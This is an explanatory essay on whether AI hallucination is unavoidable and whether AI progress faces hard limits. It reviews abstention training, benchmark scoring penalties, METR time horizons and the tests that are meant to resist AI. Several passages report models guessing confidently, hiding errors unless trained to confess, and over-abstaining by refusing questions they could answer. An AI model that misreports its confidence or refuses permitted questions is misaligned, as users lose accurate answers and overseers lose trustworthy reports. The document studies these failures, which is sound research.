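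Part of LeCun's argument still holds despite these objections. At any fixed rate of uncorrected errors, however small, a long enough task will usually fail. To keep the same chance of success on a task ten times as long, a model has to cut its rate of uncorrected errors to about a tenth. The same is true of people, offices and factories, and they cope by checking their work.

Producing one word at a time doesn't set models apart either. Kalai and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that human speakers do the same. Any set of probabilities over whole texts can also be written as probabilities for each next word, so the word-by-word format does not by itself create errors. A model's limited computing power may still cause it to begin a sentence that it can't finish truthfully.

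### Which kinds of hallucination are unavoidable

The results support different claims, and each leaves a different way out.

| Claim | When it holds | Way out | Does it also apply to people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models make errors about facts missing from their training text | The model is calibrated to that text | Abstain or look the fact up | Yes, if they guess at such facts |
| Every model errs on some question | The truth can be any computable function | Make the errors very rare; use outside information | Yes, if human thought is computable |
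| A model that stops erring leaves out valid texts | The examples can't settle which language is right, and the algorithm belongs to a large class | Accept incomplete coverage | Probably, if they learn under the same rules |
| Longer answers are almost always wrong | Errors are independent and uncorrected | Check and correct | Yes, under the same assumptions |

The Decoder is therefore half right to say that hallucination is a by-product of probability-based design and that no patch will remove it. Kalai and colleagues show that hallucination is a by-product of pretraining, but their counterexample shows that the finished system need not hallucinate. No model will answer every question correctly, because some have no answer that anyone can find, but a model can still avoid giving wrong answers to those questions.

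None of these proofs tests Amodei's comparison, because none includes a human error rate. The bound on one-off facts is the closest to something measurable, but it applies to pretrained models before developers turn them into chatbots. A person who says "I don't know" when asked for a stranger's birthday will make far fewer errors than such a model, and so will a chatbot that has learned to do the same.

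To show that hallucination blocks AGI, a theorem would have to cover systems that can abstain, search and check their work, and put their errors above the level that general intelligence can tolerate. That level is above zero, since people have general intelligence and still make errors. The theorems on hallucination meet neither condition, so they give no reason to reject Amodei's claim that hallucination isn't a hard block. They don't prove him right either, because a problem can be solvable in principle and still never be solved in practice. Experiments are needed to measure how often models catch their own errors and how reliably they abstain when they should.

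## Experiments that try to reduce hallucination

If hallucination is an engineering problem, developers should be able to reduce it without making a model much less useful. Researchers have tried changing how tests score wrong answers, how developers train models, and a model's internal computation before it writes its first word. In several experiments errors fell by about two-thirds, but the models usually lost some correct answers too.

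### What a wrong answer should cost

On a test that counts only correct answers, "I don't know" scores nothing and a guess may earn a point, so even a model with a 1% chance of being right does better on average by guessing. Developers use such tests to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to end up with versions that guess. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Under WildBench's marking scheme, "I don't know" may still get only 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer that contains hallucinations may get 5 or 6.

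A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and an abstention scores 0. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − L × (1 − p) points from answering. That is more than zero only if:

- p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, as in AA-Omniscience's net score, answering raises a model's expected score when it is more than 50% confident. That threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. At a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2.

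Testers have usually applied such penalties afterwards, without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which puts the scoring rule in the question. They mostly word the rule as a reward for abstaining. For example, if abstaining earns 75% of a point, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure, which is the same threshold as with a penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer.

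An instruction of this kind can greatly change how often a model abstains. Kalai and colleagues reran SimpleQA on GPT-5-mini, which had abstained far more often than o4-mini in OpenAI's earlier comparison. Without a stated rule, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. When the question included a rule that only correct answers would earn credit, it abstained on 1.5%. It got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%, and 76.7% wrong.

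GPT-5-mini had chosen well which answers to withhold. When it answered about 62 more questions per 100, it got only 6 more right. If it did equally well both times on the questions it had already answered, only about 9% of the withheld answers would have been correct, compared with 43% of the ones it gave freely.

### Comparing two answers

Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to catch errors in frontier models. A model answers the same question twice, independently, and then checks whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and abstains if they don't. The idea is that a date the model has learned will come out the same both times, while a guessed date will often change.

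Kalai and colleagues tried this in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with four models at their default settings. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention a scoring rule. They report accuracy and the net score, and the difference between the two is the share of wrong answers.

| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Wrong, share of given answers |
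|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% | 45% → 37% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors from three of the models, but only a third of Claude's. Claude already abstained on about a third of the questions without the check, so it had probably avoided many of the errors that are easiest to catch.

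The check also removed correct answers from all four models, between 3 and 13 per 100 questions. This happens when a model's first answer is right and its second is wrong. If a model gets a particular question right seven times in ten, this will happen 21% of the time. For GPT-5, the check removed 30 wrong answers and 7 correct ones per 100 questions, which is worthwhile for almost any serious use. But on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers, it would have lowered GPT-5's score from 49% to 42%, giving a developer a reason to leave the check out.

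Stating the rule removed that conflict. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the check raised every model's net score, from 18 to 30 in GPT-5's case. When there was no penalty, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose by one or two points. Even without the check, stating the penalty raised Grok 4's net score from 2 to 22, but Gemini 3 Pro's rose only from 43 to 46.

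The models did much worse under the higher penalties. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by refusing every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong, although its instructions favoured answering only above 75% confidence. At a penalty of 9, it means that more than a tenth were wrong. The check also improved the scores at both penalties.

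Comparing a model's answers to the same question can't catch an error that the model repeats. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a program that blocked answers if they varied too much or had too little support in the supplied text. When two sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini tended to pick one and give the same answer each time. The right response was to abstain, but the program let through a confident answer to seven of the ten questions of this kind. Ten questions are too few to estimate the failure rate reliably.

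### Training a model to abstain

Developers can also score abstentions above wrong answers during post-training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared two scoring rules on the same models. One gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including an abstention, while the other gave 0 for an abstention.

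Their training method scores each answer relative to the others in its group. If one answer is wrong and another is "I don't know", the right-or-wrong rule gives both −1, and the model learns nothing from the difference. Under the other rule, the abstention scores higher and becomes more likely. When most of a group's answers are correct, the abstention scores below the average and becomes less likely.

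The table shows averages over four sets of factual questions for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, without access to documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, share of given answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| Reward that spares abstention | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

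The right-or-wrong reward produced a model that always answered. The other reward cut errors by more than 60%, but the resulting model gave about one fewer correct answer per 100 questions than the original model and about six fewer than the model that always answered.

Qwen2.5 7B, a model from Alibaba, lost more correct answers as it became more cautious. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts in a chain, its error rate fell from 84.8% with the right-or-wrong reward to 5.3%, but its share of correct answers also fell, from 13.2% to 3.6%. It refused to answer 91% of the questions, and about 60% of the answers it gave were wrong.

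An older method, R-Tuning, trains a model to say "I don't know" to questions it got wrong in all of 256 attempts. It did worse overall than Wei and colleagues' reward. Averaged over the four sets, Qwen got 9.8% of questions right and 11.3% wrong with R-Tuning, compared with 18.6% right and 12.9% wrong with the reward. Developers can also tune the size of the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

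*KARL* (2026) reports that the same fixed rewards (+1, 0 and −1) can also drive a model into an "abstention trap" early in training. If a model gets most questions wrong at first, most groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always earns the higher reward. Wei and colleagues' method works because of this same comparison, so success may depend on how many of the training questions a model can already answer.

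*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a model that rarely answers may fail to recover. In this analysis, if a model answers with probability a, training changes its tendency to answer in proportion to a × (1 − a). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so a model that rarely answers learns very little. Developers normally add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but that pull shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero to zero, which looks like progress.

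Within ten training steps in their experiments, a model with 1.5 billion weights stopped answering questions that it could still solve. A model with 7 billion weights eventually escaped this collapse in the only run they tried. Their proof for full text generation doesn't cover a standard language model. Frontier developers evidently manage to avoid the collapse, since GPT-5-mini often abstains but still answers when told to.

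Che and colleagues suggest separating the answer from the decision to show it. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence, c, between 0 and 1. Its reward for the report is 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right and 1 − c² if it is wrong, so a model that is right 70% of the time does best on average by reporting 0.7. The developer then hides answers below a chosen confidence threshold. Training never rewards silence, so the model can't gradually learn to stay silent. In their experiments, the approach simultaneously raised accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered, though only in small models.

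### Reasoning models and the case of o3

Training for mathematical reasoning usually rewards only a correct final answer. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that this training can cut a model's refusals of unanswerable questions by more than 80%. In one example, someone erases a number from a set of consecutive positive whole numbers on a blackboard, the average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the model is asked which number was erased. In the original problem, the numbers begin with 1, but the altered version leaves this out. A model with the standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. That answer fits, but so does 21 if the numbers run from 18 to 52.

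Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. On a test of unanswerable problems, refusals rose from 1% to 73% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0% to 75% for Llama 3.1 8B. The models also refused more often on questions outside mathematics, such as "where are all aliens located?" Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by 0 to 10 points. But the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, still refused only 1% of the unanswerable problems, so the reward alone was not enough.

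The best-known rise in hallucination came with two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) published their system card, a report on safety tests, on 16 April. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, the older model o1 got 47% right and had a hallucination rate of 16%. o3 got 59% right with a hallucination rate of 33%, and o4-mini got 36% right with a rate of 48%. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's result to its size, saying that smaller models know less and tend to hallucinate more. It said that o3 made more claims overall, both right and wrong, but did not know why.

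If both figures are shares of all questions, as their totals suggest, o1 declined 37% of them and o3 declined 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. The difference in hallucination rates was smaller on SimpleQA, at 44% for o1 and 51% for o3. Reinforcement learning can't fully explain the difference, because OpenAI also used it to train o1.

Other studies disagree about whether reasoning training increases hallucination. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found much more hallucination on three benchmarks after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long worked solutions. Its authors traced most of the errors they examined to faulty reasoning steps, and suspect that rewarding only the final answer leaves such steps uncorrected. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that hallucination generally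 fell when developers trained a model on sample solutions and then used reinforcement learning. Leaving out either stage tended to increase hallucination. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, treats the question as open.

The rise did not last, at least among OpenAI's small reasoning models, where GPT-5-thinking-mini guessed far less often than o4-mini. Reasoning training therefore makes guessing more likely under some rewards, but developers can use it without accepting more hallucination.

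### What happens inside a model before it answers

Researchers can look for the decision to answer or abstain in a model's internal calculations. Earlier work had identified circuits (groups of components that work together) that register whether a model recognizes a name or other subject. When these circuits misfire, the model may invent facts about something it doesn't know. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the next step, where a model answers a question despite containing signs that the question is unanswerable.

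They measured the choice between answering and abstaining just before the first word, using the scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities. They took the highest score of any token that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score of any that would begin an abstention. A positive result means the model leans towards answering. In 97.6% of cases, the sign matched whether the model went on to answer or abstain.

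In ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights, this margin was higher for a randomly chosen answerable question than for a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time. But on average, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a positive margin. The models contained information about which questions they couldn't answer, but often didn't use it.

The researchers looked for the components responsible by fitting an adjustable gate to each one and finding which gates resisted being opened or closed. Typically about 5% of a model's components mattered. Those that promoted answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result.

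Changing these components did change the models' choices. When Nguyen and colleagues moderately strengthened the components that favour abstaining, the share of unanswerable questions with a margin towards answering fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but needless abstention on answerable questions rose by almost as much, from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the other components had the reverse effect. The intervention changed how cautious the models were but did not make them better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions.

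A small separate program did better by using the activity of the same components to decide whether the model should answer. It raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 points, to 81.4%, and reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. If the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as the other figures suggest, the program still let the model answer about 24% of the unanswerable ones, so most of the improvement came from fewer needless abstentions.

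This work covers only questions that nobody could answer from the information available. Giving the wrong birth year for a real poet is a different error, and the model may contain no sign of it. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their main result on two models with 27 and 35 billion weights, but only a frontier developer can run such an experiment on its own closed models.

### The price of fewer errors

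The main drawback in all these experiments is unanswered questions. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of SimpleQA questions, and although most of its withheld answers would have been wrong, a user who wanted a best guess got nothing. Simple instructions have a similar drawback. When Hintsanen told GPT-4o to abstain if it lacked evidence, the model stopped inventing answers but also refused one of ten questions that it could have answered.

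Running a model twice and comparing the results more than doubles the computation. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,778.56 on their experiment, or less than two cents for each of roughly 173,000 answers, including the comparisons. That cost would be negligible for a law firm but significant for the operator of a free chatbot with millions of users. Reading the model's confidence from its internal activity should cost much less because it needs no second answer.

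Users may also prefer a chatbot that answers, since a flawed answer can help more than a refusal. WildBench's marking scheme reflects this preference. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers, as Kalai and colleagues concede, so the developer has to guess. Someone who asks what an acronym stands for can tolerate more errors than someone who asks how many people a lift can carry.

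### Wrong incentives or a missing ability

Kalai and colleagues attribute hallucination largely to bad incentives, and their test of GPT-5-mini may be the best evidence for this. The model mostly withheld answers that would have been wrong, and a one-sentence instruction was enough to make it guess. Training that no longer penalized abstention also removed most errors from a model that otherwise always answered.

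OpenAI has since trained a version of GPT-5 to confess its misbehaviour after answering. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that in five tests for hallucination, the model made something up and admitted it 39.2% of the time, and made something up without admitting it only 2.9% of the time. It therefore admitted about 93% of its hallucinations, though it also confessed falsely in 11% of cases. If a model can recognize most of its false statements after making them, better incentives might stop it from making them.

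The results with high penalties are evidence against the incentive explanation. All four frontier models were told the scoring rule, yet they gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by not answering at all. Wei and colleagues changed the training itself, and 40% of the answers their Llama model gave were still wrong. Their result addresses the possible objection that a sentence in a prompt can't undo training that rewarded guessing. Their rule gave one point for a right answer and took one away for a wrong one, so a model that could accurately estimate its chance of being right would have abstained whenever it was more likely to be wrong. Qwen didn't do this on MuSiQue. Asking a model to confess its errors also can't catch the ones it doesn't recognize, and checking an answer against a second one can't reveal an error that appears in both.

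Knowing more may even make it harder for a model to judge whether it can answer. In OpenAI's summary, Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to work out whether it knows enough. They add that judging confidence takes much less computation than getting every answer right, so this difficulty is no reason to expect a hard limit.

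The two explanations probably account for different errors. For three of the four frontier models, a single extra answer exposed about two-thirds of the mistakes, which suggests that the models had usable signs of doubt but did not use them. The check missed the remaining third, and for those mistakes the models may lack the ability to tell what they know from what they don't. People, including the students in the overclaiming experiments, also lack this ability to some degree.

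## The evidence behind the claim that AI meets no hard limits

Hallucination is only one of the obstacles that Amodei dismissed. His remark about "hard blocks" covered everything that people have said AI can't do, and it could mean any of three things:

- Nobody has observed a hard limit so far.
- Current methods have no hard limit, so bigger models, more data and more training will be enough.
- No hard limit exists in principle, whatever method developers use.

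Test results bear directly on the first reading. They support the second only by extrapolation, and no test score could establish the third.

### Which reading Amodei's words support

"They're nowhere to be seen" fits the first reading. But his next sentence in the report that BusinessGhana reprinted, "There's no such thing", is a much stronger claim.

He was more careful in a late 2024 interview, published in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He recalled hearing over ten years that models could learn grammar but not meaning, that they could write a sensible sentence but not a sensible paragraph, and most recently that data would run out or that models couldn't reason. Each time, he said, either researchers found a way around the problem or larger models solved it. He concluded that progress would probably continue, but conceded that "nothing but inductive inference"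 supports this.

Amodei also listed what might stop progress before AI reaches human level. Good training data could run out, though he would bet against it. Even a hundred-billion-dollar computing cluster might be too small. Models might also stop improving for no known reason, and might then need a new architecture. He wouldn't make such a list if he believed that current methods have no limits, so the interview supports the first reading, together with a forecast that the run will continue.

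His view of human-level ability was closer to the third reading. His "strong instinct" was that there is no ceiling below the human level, because people can understand the patterns involved. Human brains show that some physical system can reach that level, but not that a language model can. Above that level, he expected the ceiling to vary by field, with a lot of room for improvement in biology and perhaps very little in settling conflicts between people.

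### What a scaling law predicts

Amodei's confidence began with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to measurements of how models improve as developers make them larger or train them on more data. In early 2020 he and his colleagues, including Jared Kaplan, published the best-known early ones in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For model size, with enough data and training, they found:

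- L = (C / N)^0.076

In the formula L = C × N^−0.076, L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, N is the number of weights and C is a constant. A model ten times larger has a loss about 16% lower, since 10^−0.076 is about 0.84. Loss fell along similar curves as data and computing power increased. Amodei recalled that the same pattern appeared later in 2020 for images, video and mathematics.

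In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. A model with 70 billion weights could beat one with 280 billion if it trained on over four times as much text. Their formula also included a minimum loss that no amount of scaling removes, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. Even a perfect predictor would have this loss, so it is not a limit on ability.

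A scaling law is an observed regularity with no agreed explanation. Amodei suggested that language contains a long tail of rare patterns, which models gradually pick up as they grow, but called this "pure speculation". The law predicts loss, not whether a model can do a particular job. Because each 16% reduction in loss takes a tenfold increase in model size, developers could run out of money or electricity while the law still held.

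### Capability indices are still rising

Capability indices track what models can do more directly, by combining many benchmarks into one score. The best known comes from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Neither figure shows a slowdown.

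Anthropic's own models seem to be improving faster than before. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, and found no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

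This is probably the best independent support for the first reading, because METR had unusual access, but outsiders can't check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that the estimate covers only easily measured tasks.

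### Two tests designed to resist AI

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it in as few actions as possible. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

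Astra also scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes each model selects. The other harness preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built. Only the 62.7% score is comparable with the score from March.

The harness affects scores more than one might expect. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning switched off and OpenAI's features on. TNW also corrects a widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, because Sol's score came from the standard harness.

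Even Sol could do more than its score suggested. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. With OpenAI's harness, Sol completed all six levels. Some of the apparent barrier therefore came from limits on what the models could remember between moves. That makes overcoming it less impressive, but it also fits Amodei's view that engineering can overcome such obstacles.

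Before the launch, ARC Prize predicted that an AI might solve the games but would need many more actions than people. In the harness with OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels.

The second test, FrontierMath Tier 4, is a set of research-level mathematics problems collected by Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Between those dates, Epoch corrected the set and reduced it from 50 problems to 43. Dropping problems can't explain much of the rise, because 5% of the original 50 is two or three problems, and even if all of them were kept, the earlier score would have been at most 7% of 43. Corrected answers may have turned a few failures into passes, but not enough to explain a gain of more than 90 points.

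Both results show that something experts had deliberately made difficult for AI was not a hard limit. Neither shows that AI has general intelligence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize disagrees because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

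### How long a task can a model finish?

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR first times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form:

- Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

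Here t is the time a person needs for a task, b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

The original paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that frontier horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's enlarged suite, described in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), had 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. If a model solves most of those, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% lies beyond the data. METR therefore warned that measurements above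 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR released an update with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is less certain than it sounds, because METR had to estimate how long people would take on the added tasks.

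Independent analysts trust the trend more than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for models as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours.

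The tasks are also unusually tidy, in that each is self-contained and has clear instructions and a result that software can check. METR compares the people it times to new hires, who lack the background that experienced staff have. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons.

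### The price of reliability

A success rate of 50% is too low for most work. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) reported when GPT-5 came out that its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. These two figures determine the curve in METR's formula, with b at about 0.81, and the curve can be used to estimate the horizon at higher success rates.

| Success rate | GPT-5's time horizon | Basis |
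|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | Measured |
| 80% | 25 minutes | Measured |
| 95% | About 4 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 99% | About half a minute | Calculated from the curve |

The last two rows are rough. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

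The gap between what models can do at 50% and 80% success looks more like a delay than a hard limit. In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview could complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time, so within a year a frontier model could do reliably what GPT-5 could do only half the time. METR finds very similar trends at both success rates and expects the same at higher ones. But as long as the ratio stays the same, the tasks a model can do reliably will be far shorter than those in the headline figures, which are based on 50% success.

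Running a model again doesn't necessarily help. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). If every question were equally hard, that would mean a 91% success rate per attempt (0.91^5 is about 0.625). If difficulty varies as much as it did for GPT-5, GPT-6.2 Astra may never get some of the remaining questions right.

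Figures from real work are much less impressive than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the success rate of the company's coding agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates ranged from 25% for writing code that serves models to users to 79% for monitoring training runs.

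In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that AI agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark would give task lengths 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google for the same success rate. Some of that difference arises because METR bases task lengths on the time newcomers take, which may be up to ten times as long as an expert in the field would need. The rest is probably because work at the companies is messier than the benchmark tasks.

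Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. But researchers may have given the models harder tasks as they improved, which would hide some of the progress. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks still doubled in seven months, so the evidence suggests slower progress on real work but not a barrier.

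### What became of the predicted barriers

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus magazine. He argued that scaling laws were observations that might not last, and that larger models were already faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He thought real progress would require hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules.

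The FrontierMath results are hard to reconcile with Marcus's wall if he meant that progress in reasoning would stop. His claim held up much better on truthfulness. More than four years after his essay, Claude Fable 5.1 was still wrong in about a quarter of the answers it gave on AA-Omniscience. But the essay set no score or date for the wall, so nobody can say exactly when the claim would have been refuted.

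Marcus still doubts that language models alone can lead to AGI, and he has pointed to their use of code as support for hybrid systems. Astra's behavior gives this argument some support. When ARC Prize let the model run its own programs, it wrote search algorithms and planners for each game, and in one maze game it built separate solvers for navigation, combat and moving patrols. But a model writing its own symbolic programs is also an example of the neural network approach overcoming an obstacle.

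LeCun made a prediction that was easier to test. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it, because this is too obvious for any text to explain. By 2023, OpenAI's chatbots were answering the question correctly. His example may have entered their training data, but they could handle variations on it too. LeCun still believes that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, and he has left Meta to start a company that builds models of the physical world. The chatbots' correct answers don't settle that question, because a model that can describe what happens to the object may still be unable to control a robot in a kitchen.

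The third case is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on puzzles of adjustable difficulty. Ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, and reasoning models did better on medium ones. Both scored zero on the hardest. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models fail at a higher difficulty than ordinary ones but meet "the same fundamental limitations".

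One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. A solver that knows the method perfectly but has a 0.1% chance of error on each move would solve the ten-disk puzzle about 36% of the time (0.999^1,023) and the fifteen-disk puzzle almost never. A collapse to zero accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the solver can't reason.

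*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the longest solutions in Apple's experiment exceeded the models' maximum output, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. It proposed letting models answer in other forms, such as a short program that prints the moves. Claude Opus did most of the writing, according to the acknowledgments, but anyone can check whether a puzzle is solvable. The objections don't explain every failure, because a reasoning model also failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves. Apple found real weaknesses in the models of early 2025, but its experiment couldn't show that those weaknesses were fundamental.

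Sceptical predictions have held up better when they were about the speed of progress. In the discussion of GPT-5's results, a reader called β-redex doubted that any model released in 2025 would have eight times GPT-5's time horizon. That appears to have been right, though Claude Mythos Preview passed that mark at 80% success only a few months into 2026. Another reader, Aaron Staley, noted that the AI 2027 forecast had required a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, by the end of August 2025, when the best model had about 75%. Amodei had also been optimistic about this test, guessing in late 2024 that models would probably reach 90% within a year.

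Other forecasters underestimated AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), written by someone who works at METR, said in February that software forecasts made in mid-January already looked "much too conservative". *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth in horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. The latest doubling time of 3.6 months still means a tenfold increase each year, so the slowdown has not appeared yet.

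### Whether past barriers predict future ones

Amodei's argument from experience can be put into numbers with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose each barrier has the same unknown chance of falling, and that before any evidence every value of that chance is equally plausible. If s out of n barriers have fallen, the probability that the next one falls is:

- (s + 1) / (n + 2)

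If ten out of ten barriers have fallen, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next one will fall too. But AGI might require many more barriers to fall, and a perfect record can justify much less confidence about all of them. The probability that the next ten all fall is 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21, or about 52%.

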